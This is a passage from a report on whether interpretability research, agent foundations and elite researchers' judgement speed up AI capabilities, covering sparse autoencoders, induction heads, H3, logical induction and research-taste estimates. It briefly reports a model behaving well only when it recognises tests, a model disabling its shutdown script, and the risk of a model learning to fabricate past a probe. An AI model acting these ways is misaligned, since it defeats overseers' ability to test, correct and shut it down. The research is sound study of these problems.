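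These are real explanations of small pieces of behaviour, but they cover little of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the stand-in for a small 18-layer model on its own, its first choice of next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. They had left out tokens that the original predicted easily, which made the test harder. They can correct the stand-in to match the original exactly on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but doesn't explain why.

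### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

In the modular addition network, researchers could check features against known mathematics. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to check features against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were at least useful for detecting harmful requests. Some requests were disguised with types of jailbreak that weren't in the training examples. The team compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations whose weights are fitted to labelled examples.

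The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than the original probe, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising.

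Sparse autoencoder features did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their dataset. The harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and a classifier could exploit this difference. They concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody thought to look for, but a labelled dataset and a probe work better when researchers already know what they want to detect.

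### The turn to a pragmatic programme

In late 2025 the DeepMind team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had led the work on modular addition. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's new approach, which is to pick a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and keep whatever works.

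The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that this simple subtraction did better than more complex methods. The DeepMind team also found a simple method was enough when Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. After that it always complied, and the team didn't need to look inside the network.

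Interpretability set out to supply understanding but moved some way towards what this report calls search. The DeepMind team is sure that better methods than subtraction exist, but knows no way to find them except by repeated trials on good tasks. One commenter on the post objected that great scientific advances seldom begin with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton trying to predict the effects of mechanics before inventing it. The team accepts that undirected curiosity might produce the largest discoveries, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

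### New claims about neurons

The most optimistic recent argument is that the field started from a false premise, that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made this argument in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had co-written some of the work that persuaded people of the premise. A standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

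Cammarata reports similar results for language models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes his estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and finds that about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

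A sample of 500 is large enough to keep the sampling error to about four percentage points either way. The weak point is Cammarata's definition of what counts as one meaning, which Nanda thinks is too loose. Nanda called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Mowshowitz adds that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't comparable. The essay is also preliminary, with a technical paper still to come. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly.

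Even a complete list of what each part of a model represents would not show how the parts produce an answer, which Nanda's team also knew for modular addition. Nanda illustrates this limit with a neuron for pointed shapes, which could mean something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

Another new method doesn't use the list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. If the description leaves something out, the rebuilt activation should be less accurate. AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately misaligned. Here too, the method is used to find out what a finished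 model is doing.

### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

The best documented case of interpretability contributing to a more capable design began with two papers from Anthropic, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They described a mechanism that lets a transformer repeat a pattern it has already seen. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the one before it, so "Okafor" is marked "Ms". At the second "Ms", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability that the model predicts "Okafor" next.

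Other researchers were then trying to replace attention, which compares every token with every earlier one, or about 32 million comparisons for a text of 8,000 tokens. State-space models read the text once and carry forward a summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to length, but they were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two tiny artificial tasks to investigate why. In one, which came from the work on induction heads, a model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker. In the other, it saw a list of pairs and then had to give the partner of one item. Attention solved both, while existing state-space models did poorly.

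They designed a new layer, H3, to supply what was missing. Like attention, it computes three lists of numbers for each token, *q*, *k* and *v*, and combines them as

$$y = q \otimes \text{Store}\big(\text{Shift}(k) \otimes v\big)$$

where ⊗ multiplies lists entry by entry. Shift passes on the *k* of the preceding token, so the multiplication inside the brackets ties each token to the one before it. Store adds these ties to a running memory. Multiplying by *q* then retrieves whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. This is roughly the induction mechanism, rebuilt without attention.

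H3 solved the artificial tasks, and its perplexity on real text came within 0.4 points of a transformer's. A version that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point, in models with 125 million parameters. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues then used harder recall tests to choose among designs in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). On texts of about 2,000 tokens, their Hyena models matched small transformers with 20% less training compute.

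The recall tests turned out to be too easy. In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 models and found that the best designs of this family still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Weaker recall of earlier text accounted for 82% of the gap, even though these designs had passed the tests. The tests required a single lookup, whereas real text requires many at varying distances. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled earlier text better than one of the new designs with 1.4 billion.

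Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer, but later models build on both. Gu and Dao simplified the H3 layer for Mamba in 2023, and open hybrid models such as AI21's Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron-H combine Mamba-type layers with a smaller number of attention layers. A later version of Hyena is part of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA, where attention takes a lot of compute because the sequences are very long. Interpretability researchers then studied Evo 2. Goodfire's *Research*, a dated list of the company's publications, has two entries on the model from 2025.

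How much credit interpretability deserves is debatable. Researchers at DeepMind used a version of the task with the list of pairs in 2014, before the field existed, to test networks with an external memory. The later discovery of induction heads gave researchers a reason to think that this kind of recall matters in real language models, and a mechanism to imitate.

### Using interpretability during training

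Goodfire is trying to build a business on improving models this way. In a February 2026 essay, it compares current training to steering a bus while looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror, and proposes "intentional design", in which developers use interpretability to control what a model learns. It announced the idea alongside a $150 million funding round, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026).

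An early proof of concept reduces hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. A probe checks the model's activations for signs of fabrication, and its output forms part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The model could learn to fabricate in ways that the probe misses. Goodfire's researchers discussed this risk on the podcast and argued for shaping what training rewards instead of working against the gradient.

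Goodfire published a second method in June 2026 as *Predictive Data Debugging*. It is meant to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before developers train on it, so that they can intervene if the data would strengthen an unwanted feature. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026), Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, says the company has replicated the method at the scale of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models. So far, Goodfire has presented both methods mainly as ways to remove bad behaviour. But a model that makes fewer things up is arguably also more capable, because users can rely on more of its answers.

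### Would better interpretability speed up capabilities research?

Some AI safety researchers worry that interpretability will help make models more capable. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Magdalena Wache presented H3 as a real example of this risk, which people had mostly discussed in theory. The general argument is that engineers improve machines faster when they can see why the machines fail. A researcher who knows that a model lacks a recall mechanism, and not just that its loss is higher, can design one. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, such diagnoses should become much easier.

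The usual reply is that interpretability explains finished models, while capabilities researchers need to know how to train better ones. Lindsey's team compares language models to organisms, whose intricate mechanisms evolved through a simple process. A biologist can understand an eye in detail without learning how to make evolution faster. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers can trace how Haiku works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. But the trace doesn't show what data or learning rate would have produced a better Haiku, which is a question for learning mechanics.

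Simple methods also compete with interpretability. Probes beat sparse autoencoders, and reading a model's written reasoning explained Gemini's behaviour. A laboratory that wants a lower loss can measure it directly, so it has little reason to wait for an explanation if ten trials cost less than finding one.

I think the reply is right about most published work, but it assumes a clean division between the finished model and its training, which data methods blur. Developers mostly choose data by trial and error, and data was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's tests. If a tool could accurately predict which abilities a dataset will strengthen, it would replace some of the most valuable experiments in the field, even though it began as a way to interpret finished networks.

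### The record against the three signs

Interpretability researchers make many correct predictions, but most are about what an existing model will do when they alter it, as when they swapped Texas for California. The closest example to a predicted improvement is H3, whose designers identified a missing ability, built a layer to supply it and got a better language model. The same kind of reasoning then led people to misjudge how far Hyena had caught up with attention.

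The recall tests reduce the resources needed for trials, because researchers can reject a weak design without training it on real text. Whether they also reduce the number of large trials depends on how well the scores predict performance at scale. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Poli, Thomas and colleagues trained more than 500 language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that scores on small artificial tasks tracked performance at scale. This makes the tasks a good way to screen designs, although researchers had to run a very large search to establish it.

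There is little evidence from the largest training runs that interpretability improves models. Anthropic's documented use of interpretability on Sonnet 4.5 was an audit of a model that already existed. Mamba-type layers have reached large open models, but their designers had long since moved on from the original account of induction heads and were choosing among variants by experiment. Goodfire's data method could provide stronger evidence if a developer used its predictions to choose a training set, and the resulting model outperformed one trained on data the developer chose by ordinary trials with the same compute.

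## What agent foundations has achieved and whether capabilities research uses it

Agent foundations studies what it means for any system to reason, plan and pursue goals, while deep learning theory and interpretability study neural networks that people already know how to train. The work is mathematical and conceptual, and most of it comes from people worried about AI safety. For years its main center was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand reasoning and goals well enough to deliberately design a system, whereas today's developers train one and then examine it to find out what they have made.

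Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained why MIRI pursued what he calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He thinks people could reach human-level AI by hill-climbing, without any coherent idea of what they were building, because evolution produced human intelligence that way. But evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans, who invented birth control, and MIRI wanted to avoid a similar surprise with AI. He didn't expect engineers to learn directly from the results what to build.

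### A market in unproved statements

Someone can know exactly how a program works and still be unsure of its output because they haven't had time to run it. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, but a real one would give φ a probability of about 10% until it had calculated the digit.

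*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. In an imagined market, each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. Each day, a slow theorem prover publishes new proofs, and simple programs called traders buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible profits grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (a standard definition of "efficient") can exploit its prices.

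This condition implies that the prices of a statement and its negation must eventually add up to $1. If one costs 30 cents and the other 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be certain of a dollar, without knowing what the statement means, and it could repeat this every day. Every price must also eventually settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader that bought one share at 40 and sold it at 60 would make 20 cents on each swing and never risk more than one share. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor learns to recognise families of provable statements long before the prover reaches them.

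Garrabrant's team also built an algorithm that satisfies the condition. Each day it limits the budgets of a growing list of traders and merges them into one big trader. It then looks for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing. To guarantee that such prices exist, the algorithm makes traders change their orders gradually as prices change. The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. If their orders shrink smoothly to zero instead, the price can rest very close to 50 cents, and the reasoner avoids the paradox.

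The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend logical inductors for that. They also prove that nobody can compute, in general, how long a provable statement's price will take to approach $1. If someone could compute these deadlines, they could also determine whether any statement is provable, which no program can do. They would only have to wait for either a proof or a missed deadline, because an unprovable statement's price always settles below $1 and would eventually miss its deadline. Users also can't direct a logical inductor to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on the method and calls it the crown jewel of research on logical uncertainty, but that paper is theoretical too.

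### The agent that takes five dollars

While logical induction is about what to believe, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is about how to act. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could generate its observations, gives a program half as much weight for each extra bit of length, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it does well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone playing a video game, who never has to think about their own brain because it isn't in the game.

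A real agent is part of the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world in its memory. It may meet copies of itself or alter its own code. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that AIXI fails in this situation in the ways people had long claimed. They focus on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

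The best-known puzzle is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Let *A* be the amount it takes and *U* the amount it ends up with. The agent knows its own code. It spends a long time searching for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. That sounds safe. Now consider the statement

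$$P:\quad (A=5 \rightarrow U=5)\ \text{ and }\ (A=10 \rightarrow U=0)$$

If *P* had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of *P* would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. A proof of *P* would therefore make *P* true, and the agent can prove this much. Löb's theorem, with □ standing for "is provable", gives the rest:

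$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

So *P* does have a proof, and given enough time the agent finds it. The agent then turns down the $10 because it has correctly proved that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. It never takes the $10, so experience never corrects the mistake. Ordinary probabilities don't help either, because an agent certain that it won't take the $10 has to divide zero by zero to work out what would happen if it did.

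No language model chooses between purchases by searching for proofs about its own code, so this bug doesn't affect existing products. But the puzzle shows that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "the best action" for an agent that can predict itself. Logical induction seemed suited to finding one, because it gives sensible probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. However, Garrabrant's team could guarantee nothing about its estimates of what would follow if a false statement were true. *Embedded Agency* also leaves open how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how it could keep its own subprocesses from developing conflicting goals.

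### When two minds share a concept

Some of the newer work is about concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a long list of numbers. Alice treats the numbers as rolls of one biased die and has a variable for the die's bias, while Bob uses a big neural network. Does Bob's network contain that variable in some form?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's. If the rolls are split into two halves, Alice must be able to work out her variable from either half alone, and Bob's variables must account for everything the two halves have in common. The halves are then independent once Bob's variables are known, so the value of Alice's variable worked out from the first half is independent of the value worked out from the second. But these are the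 same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is fixed. Bob's variables therefore determine Alice's. A variable that can be worked out from either half and also accounts for everything the halves have in common is called a natural latent.

With real dice, each half gives only an estimate of the bias, so the theory also has to work approximately. In their forum post on *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call their earlier paper mediocre. That paper allowed for variables that the data don't fully determine, which kept it closer to reality but weakened the guarantees and put an ugly caveat on everything.

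Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has similar aims. Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) and compares it with compression in a follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*. Compression shrinks information by mixing it all together, whereas condensation also sorts it, so that answering a typical question requires only a small part of the whole.

These ideas are more relevant to neural networks than the five-and-ten problem is. Interpretability researchers have no list of a language model's true concepts against which to check the features they find. A theory of natural latents might give them a test, because a real concept should be recoverable from several separate parts of the data. Such a test would help researchers understand trained models, but it wouldn't necessarily show them how to train better ones.

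### MIRI's secrecy and change of course

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. Writing for outsiders took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit. MIRI also feared that its ideas might help people build more capable AI. Soares explained this fear with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. It gives a guarantee about errors but doesn't speed anything up, and MIRI could safely publish results of that sort. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to predict which of the two a new insight would resemble. A third reason for privacy was that researchers had reported shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous,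 and thinking more freely in closed retreats.

MIRI was also working on new foundations for optimisation. It wanted to replace gradient descent with something easier to understand and control, though not faster. It withheld the technical details. Soares said the older mathematical work had depended on a rare kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work.

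The *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that public communication and policy had become MIRI's top priority, because MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. MIRI kept some technical research, but the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet found funding.

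The work continued on a small scale. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that one to ten people worked full-time on natural abstractions, the research area that includes natural latents and condensation, and another one to ten on whether a self-modifying system would keep its goals. It estimates that three worked on the learning-theoretic agenda, in which Vanessa Kosoy and others seek a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI. By comparison, it estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on sparse autoencoders and related methods alone. These estimates are rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

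### Has any leading method come from this work?

There is no public sign that capabilities research uses agent foundations, though a company could be using it privately. Soares said in 2018 that machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction", and that the theory wasn't supposed to be useful to them. The important methods with well-documented histories came from elsewhere. Hoffmann's team found the Chinchilla rule by fitting curves, Yang and Hu derived μP by studying very wide networks, and OpenAI began reasoning training after noticing what GPT-4 could do. Even in mathematics, where logical induction seems especially relevant because it is about judging unproved statements, the AI models that now produce major results are trained neural networks. Their developers didn't need a practical logical inductor to build them.

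One explanation is that the theory is irrelevant to neural networks. Its theorems mostly concern ideal reasoners, or what happens after unlimited time, while a developer needs to know what a particular network will do after a finite training run. Alex Altair, who works in the field, argues in *Agent foundations* (2025) that it is neither quite mathematics nor quite science, and he finds it hard to see how experiments would bear on his work. Because researchers in the field rarely have experiments to correct them, they could take a long time to notice that a theory described the wrong kind of system.

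The other explanation is that the theory is too immature. Soares compares MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded hundreds of pages of discoveries about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Alan Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a general-purpose one. Garrabrant and colleagues point to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run. Its basic recipe is now common in machine learning: consult many predictors, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity. But they don't show that practitioners got it from Solomonoff, and people could easily have found it by trial and error.

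Both explanations predict that nobody would be using the theory yet, so the lack of use doesn't show which is right. MIRI's secrecy makes the lack of use even weaker evidence, because outsiders can't build on results they never see. Which explanation is right may not matter much for the next few years, because very few people do this work and none of the published results is close to being a training method. Soares thought that MIRI's research was less likely to influence capabilities if deep learning was already near human-level AI.

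For capabilities research to draw on the theory, the theory would first have to identify a specific change to how models are trained. For example, developers could have many small programs bet against a language model's stated probabilities, and train the model to stop losing. A model that gave 60% to both a conjecture and its negation would lose money. But developers might think of checking for consistency without the theory, so the theory would have to predict which bets matter most. The resulting model would also have to judge new conjectures better than one trained in the usual way with the same compute.

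Agent foundations might help capabilities research most by working out how a reasoner should decide what to think about next, a problem that logical induction left unsolved. Reasoning models use a lot of compute writing out their reasoning, and some of those lines of thought lead nowhere. If a theory could identify those early, developers could get the same answers with less compute, and they could measure the saving within days.

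## How much the best AI researchers add today

AI companies can still use explanations to choose only a few of the changes they try. People choose the rest by judgement, and some are better at this than others. To tell whether understanding would make progress depend more on the best researchers, we need to know how much better they are now.

Discussions of the subject often don't separate how good the best researchers are, how much progress a company would lose without them, and how much it pays them, though these can be very different. Suppose a company's best researcher finds twice as many successful experiments as a typical one, and a colleague is nearly as good. If the best researcher leaves and the colleague takes over, the company loses very little. The company may still have been right to pay the best researcher a very high salary, because a rival would have offered one.

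The top-to-median ratio is how many times more progress the best researchers would make than the median researcher, given the same resources. Nobody has measured it, and the published figures are guesses by small numbers of well-placed people.

### Guesses from inside the companies

The most quoted figures come from the background research for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. For research taste alone, excluding engineering skill, the median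 answer was 3.25.

The team in the earlier example, which needed 200 trials for each improvement, would need about 62 if its researchers had 3.25 times the taste.

No real company consists entirely of median people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland also wanted to know what a company would gain by raising its actual staff to the level of the best. They guessed that this would capture half of the gain, counting in multiples:

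$$\sqrt{6.25} = 2.5$$

The 2.5 is therefore their own adjustment, not a survey response. It implies that a company with only median researchers would progress at 40% (1/2.5) of a real company's pace. Elsewhere in the same forecast, they guess that a leading company with a tenth of its compute would also progress at 40% of its present pace. By their numbers, having only median researchers would slow a company about as much as losing nine-tenths of its compute.

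I would not put much weight on that comparison, because the evidence for both estimates is weak. The compute figure starts from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because work at the leading companies needs more compute. The talent survey had eight respondents, all friends of the people asking, who had to imagine a company that none of them had seen. They also probably identified the best person by past successes, some of which were luck, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

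The answer also depends on which median the best researchers are compared with. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading company probably has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. If so, the best people at these companies have between 10 and 30 times the taste of a typical researcher in the field. A company that already hires selectively can't gain nearly that much by becoming more selective.

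Later estimates are close to the first one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, also counts setting research directions and learning from experiments as part of taste. By default, it gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. By mid-2026, two of the forecasters had a central estimate of 4 and a third had 4.35, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of them had raised their estimate from 3.7 because of a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research. These numbers agree partly because they come from the same small circle, so they shouldn't be counted as independent estimates. A ratio between 2 and 5 seems a reasonable guess for taste within a leading company, but the evidence doesn't rule out 1.5 or 10.

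### From one researcher to a whole company

The AI Futures model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which each step up in talent multiplies taste by the same factor. If *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a researcher exceeds the median, a ratio of 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile gives

$$T(z) \approx e^{0.42z}$$

so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

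| Researcher's rank in a company of 1,000 | Standard deviations above the median | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| 500th | 0 | 1.0 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.7 |
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.7 |
| Best | 3.09 | 3.7 |

The modellers checked the shape of this curve against a survey of 12 people. If a few researchers were far ahead of everyone else, taste should rise more steeply between the 90th percentile and the top than it does over the whole upper half. In the typical answer, the two slopes were nearly equal. With so few respondents, this is only weak evidence against the existence of such a group.

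How much a company would lose without its best researcher depends on both the curve and how the company combines its people's judgement. The AI Futures model averages their judgement. For this distribution, the average is only about 1.09, because most of the staff are near the median, and removing the best of 1,000 people lowers it by about 0.25%.

Now suppose that the best researcher decides what everyone else tests, so the whole company works with a taste of 3.7. If that person leaves and the second-best takes over, with a taste of about 3.4, the company loses roughly 9% of its progress. If a median researcher takes over instead because of office politics, it loses 73%. All of these losses are compatible with the same ratio of 3.7.

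Real companies are somewhere in between. Senior researchers set directions and allocate compute, but they don't choose every experiment, and they hear other people's ideas before they decide. One critic of the model objected that averaging must understate what the top 0.3% of researchers add, since they can set the direction for others. The modellers had meant to replace the average with something more realistic but ran out of time.

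If we use the average, a real company has only 9% more taste than one where everyone is at the median. If we apply Kokotajlo and Lifland's halving rule to their taste figure of 3.25, it has 80% more. This choice is why two forecasts with overlapping authors and almost the same top-to-median ratio give very different estimates of how much the people above the median contribute. To tell whether progress depends on the best researchers, we need to know who makes the decisions as well as how talented people are.

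### Pay as evidence of ability

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salary differences as one reason they believe ability varies widely. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the most sought-after researchers earn over $30 million a year, most of their colleagues at leading companies around $1 million, and postdoctoral researchers at universities around $50,000. These figures are rough, and those for the most sought-after researchers come from news reports. If pay were proportional to ability, the best researchers would be about 600 times as good as a postdoc.

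Epoch AI argues that we should expect gaps like this even if the best researchers are only slightly better. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work reach a very large market and that buyers be unable to make up for lower quality with greater quantity. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber earns slightly more. But a singer's recording can reach everyone at once, and a listener who prefers Taylor Swift won't be satisfied by two songs from someone else. By Epoch AI's estimate, Swift made about $65 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other extremely popular singers made $5 million to $25 million, a larger gap than most people would see in the quality of their singing.

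Pay within occupations fits this pattern. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, but for truck drivers the ratio is only 1.4.

AI research meets the first condition because about a billion people use the same few models. Suppose a company takes in $20 billion a year from a model, and a slightly better researcher would raise that by 1%. That small difference in skill is worth $200 million a year to the company. If a rival could use that researcher equally well, the two companies may bid the salary up towards that amount.

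For the second condition, Epoch AI gives the example of a company with enough compute for ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of the ten and a very good researcher from two, a ratio of only 1.5. But if the company hires five more very good researchers, it still gets only two insights, because it still has ten slots and they would choose much the same experiments. It can get the third insight only by hiring the superstar.

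The example depends on the very good researchers all thinking alike. If they had different ideas, the company could collect fifty proposals and run the ten best, which might well yield three or more insights. But somebody would still have to recognise the ten best, and that takes research taste. More people help a company generate proposals, but they help much less with choosing among them when compute is scarce.

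Epoch AI's example conflicts with the equation that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, in which progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55. Under that equation, a company could match a 3.25-fold advantage in taste on the same chips by employing about 8.5 times as many ordinary researchers, whereas in Epoch AI's example no number of them would be enough. The equation may be accurate for small changes in headcount but badly wrong about replacing the best researchers, since nobody fitted it to a case in which a company tried to replace them.

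Meta allegedly offered researchers at OpenAI packages worth $100 million, but companies have reasons besides talent to pay so much. A researcher who changes employers knows which expensive experiments failed, and the new employer would otherwise need a lot of compute to find out. Many top researchers also manage teams. According to Epoch AI, companies that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize will pay a great deal to improve their chances slightly, as high-frequency traders do for a slightly faster connection. Executives could also be wrong about how much talent matters.

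High pay is still some evidence that companies see the best researchers as hard to replace with a larger number of others. If they thought thirty researchers at $1 million each could replace one at $30 million, they would presumably avoid the bidding war. But high pay is weak evidence of how much better the best researchers are, since being 1.5 times as good would be enough to explain it.

### How much of taste is experience

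People tend to talk about taste as a gift. Some writers on AI forecasting instead treat it as a stock that researchers build up by seeing the results of experiments, their own or other people's, and that loses value as the field moves on. A researcher who developed good instincts about image classifiers in 2015 would have had to relearn a lot to judge experiments on reasoning models. A simple version of this account is

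$$\frac{dT}{dt} = sE - \delta T$$

where *T* is a researcher's taste, *E* is the number of experiments they see each year, *s* is how much they learn from each, and δ is the rate at which old lessons go out of date. If nothing else changes, taste settles at

$$T = \frac{sE}{\delta}$$

If two researchers learn equally well from each experiment, but one sees 200 results a year and the other sees 50, the first ends up with four times the taste. That is about the gap that the AI Futures forecasters put between the best researchers and the median, even though these two have the same ability. Real learning must be less tidy, since the hundredth similar experiment teaches less than the first. If δ is high enough to halve a researcher's stock of taste every year, someone who stops seeing new results has a quarter of it left after two years.

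On this account, the top-to-median ratio measures a mixture of talent and access to compute. A company that gives its most trusted researchers the most chips also gives them the most practice, which makes them better and gets them more chips. Some of what they achieve would then be due to the compute. This account also explains why a company would pay so much to hire from a rival. The new hire brings lessons from experiments the rival has already paid for, though the company has to use those lessons quickly.

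Talent still matters because people differ in how much they learn from an experiment. General research habits, such as open-mindedness and careful planning, also seem to carry over between fields. But a brilliant newcomer would still need to see experiments in the new field before they could choose good ones.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of research judgement in which a person or a model predicts which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. They regard this as a skill that even experts acquire only through substantial experience.

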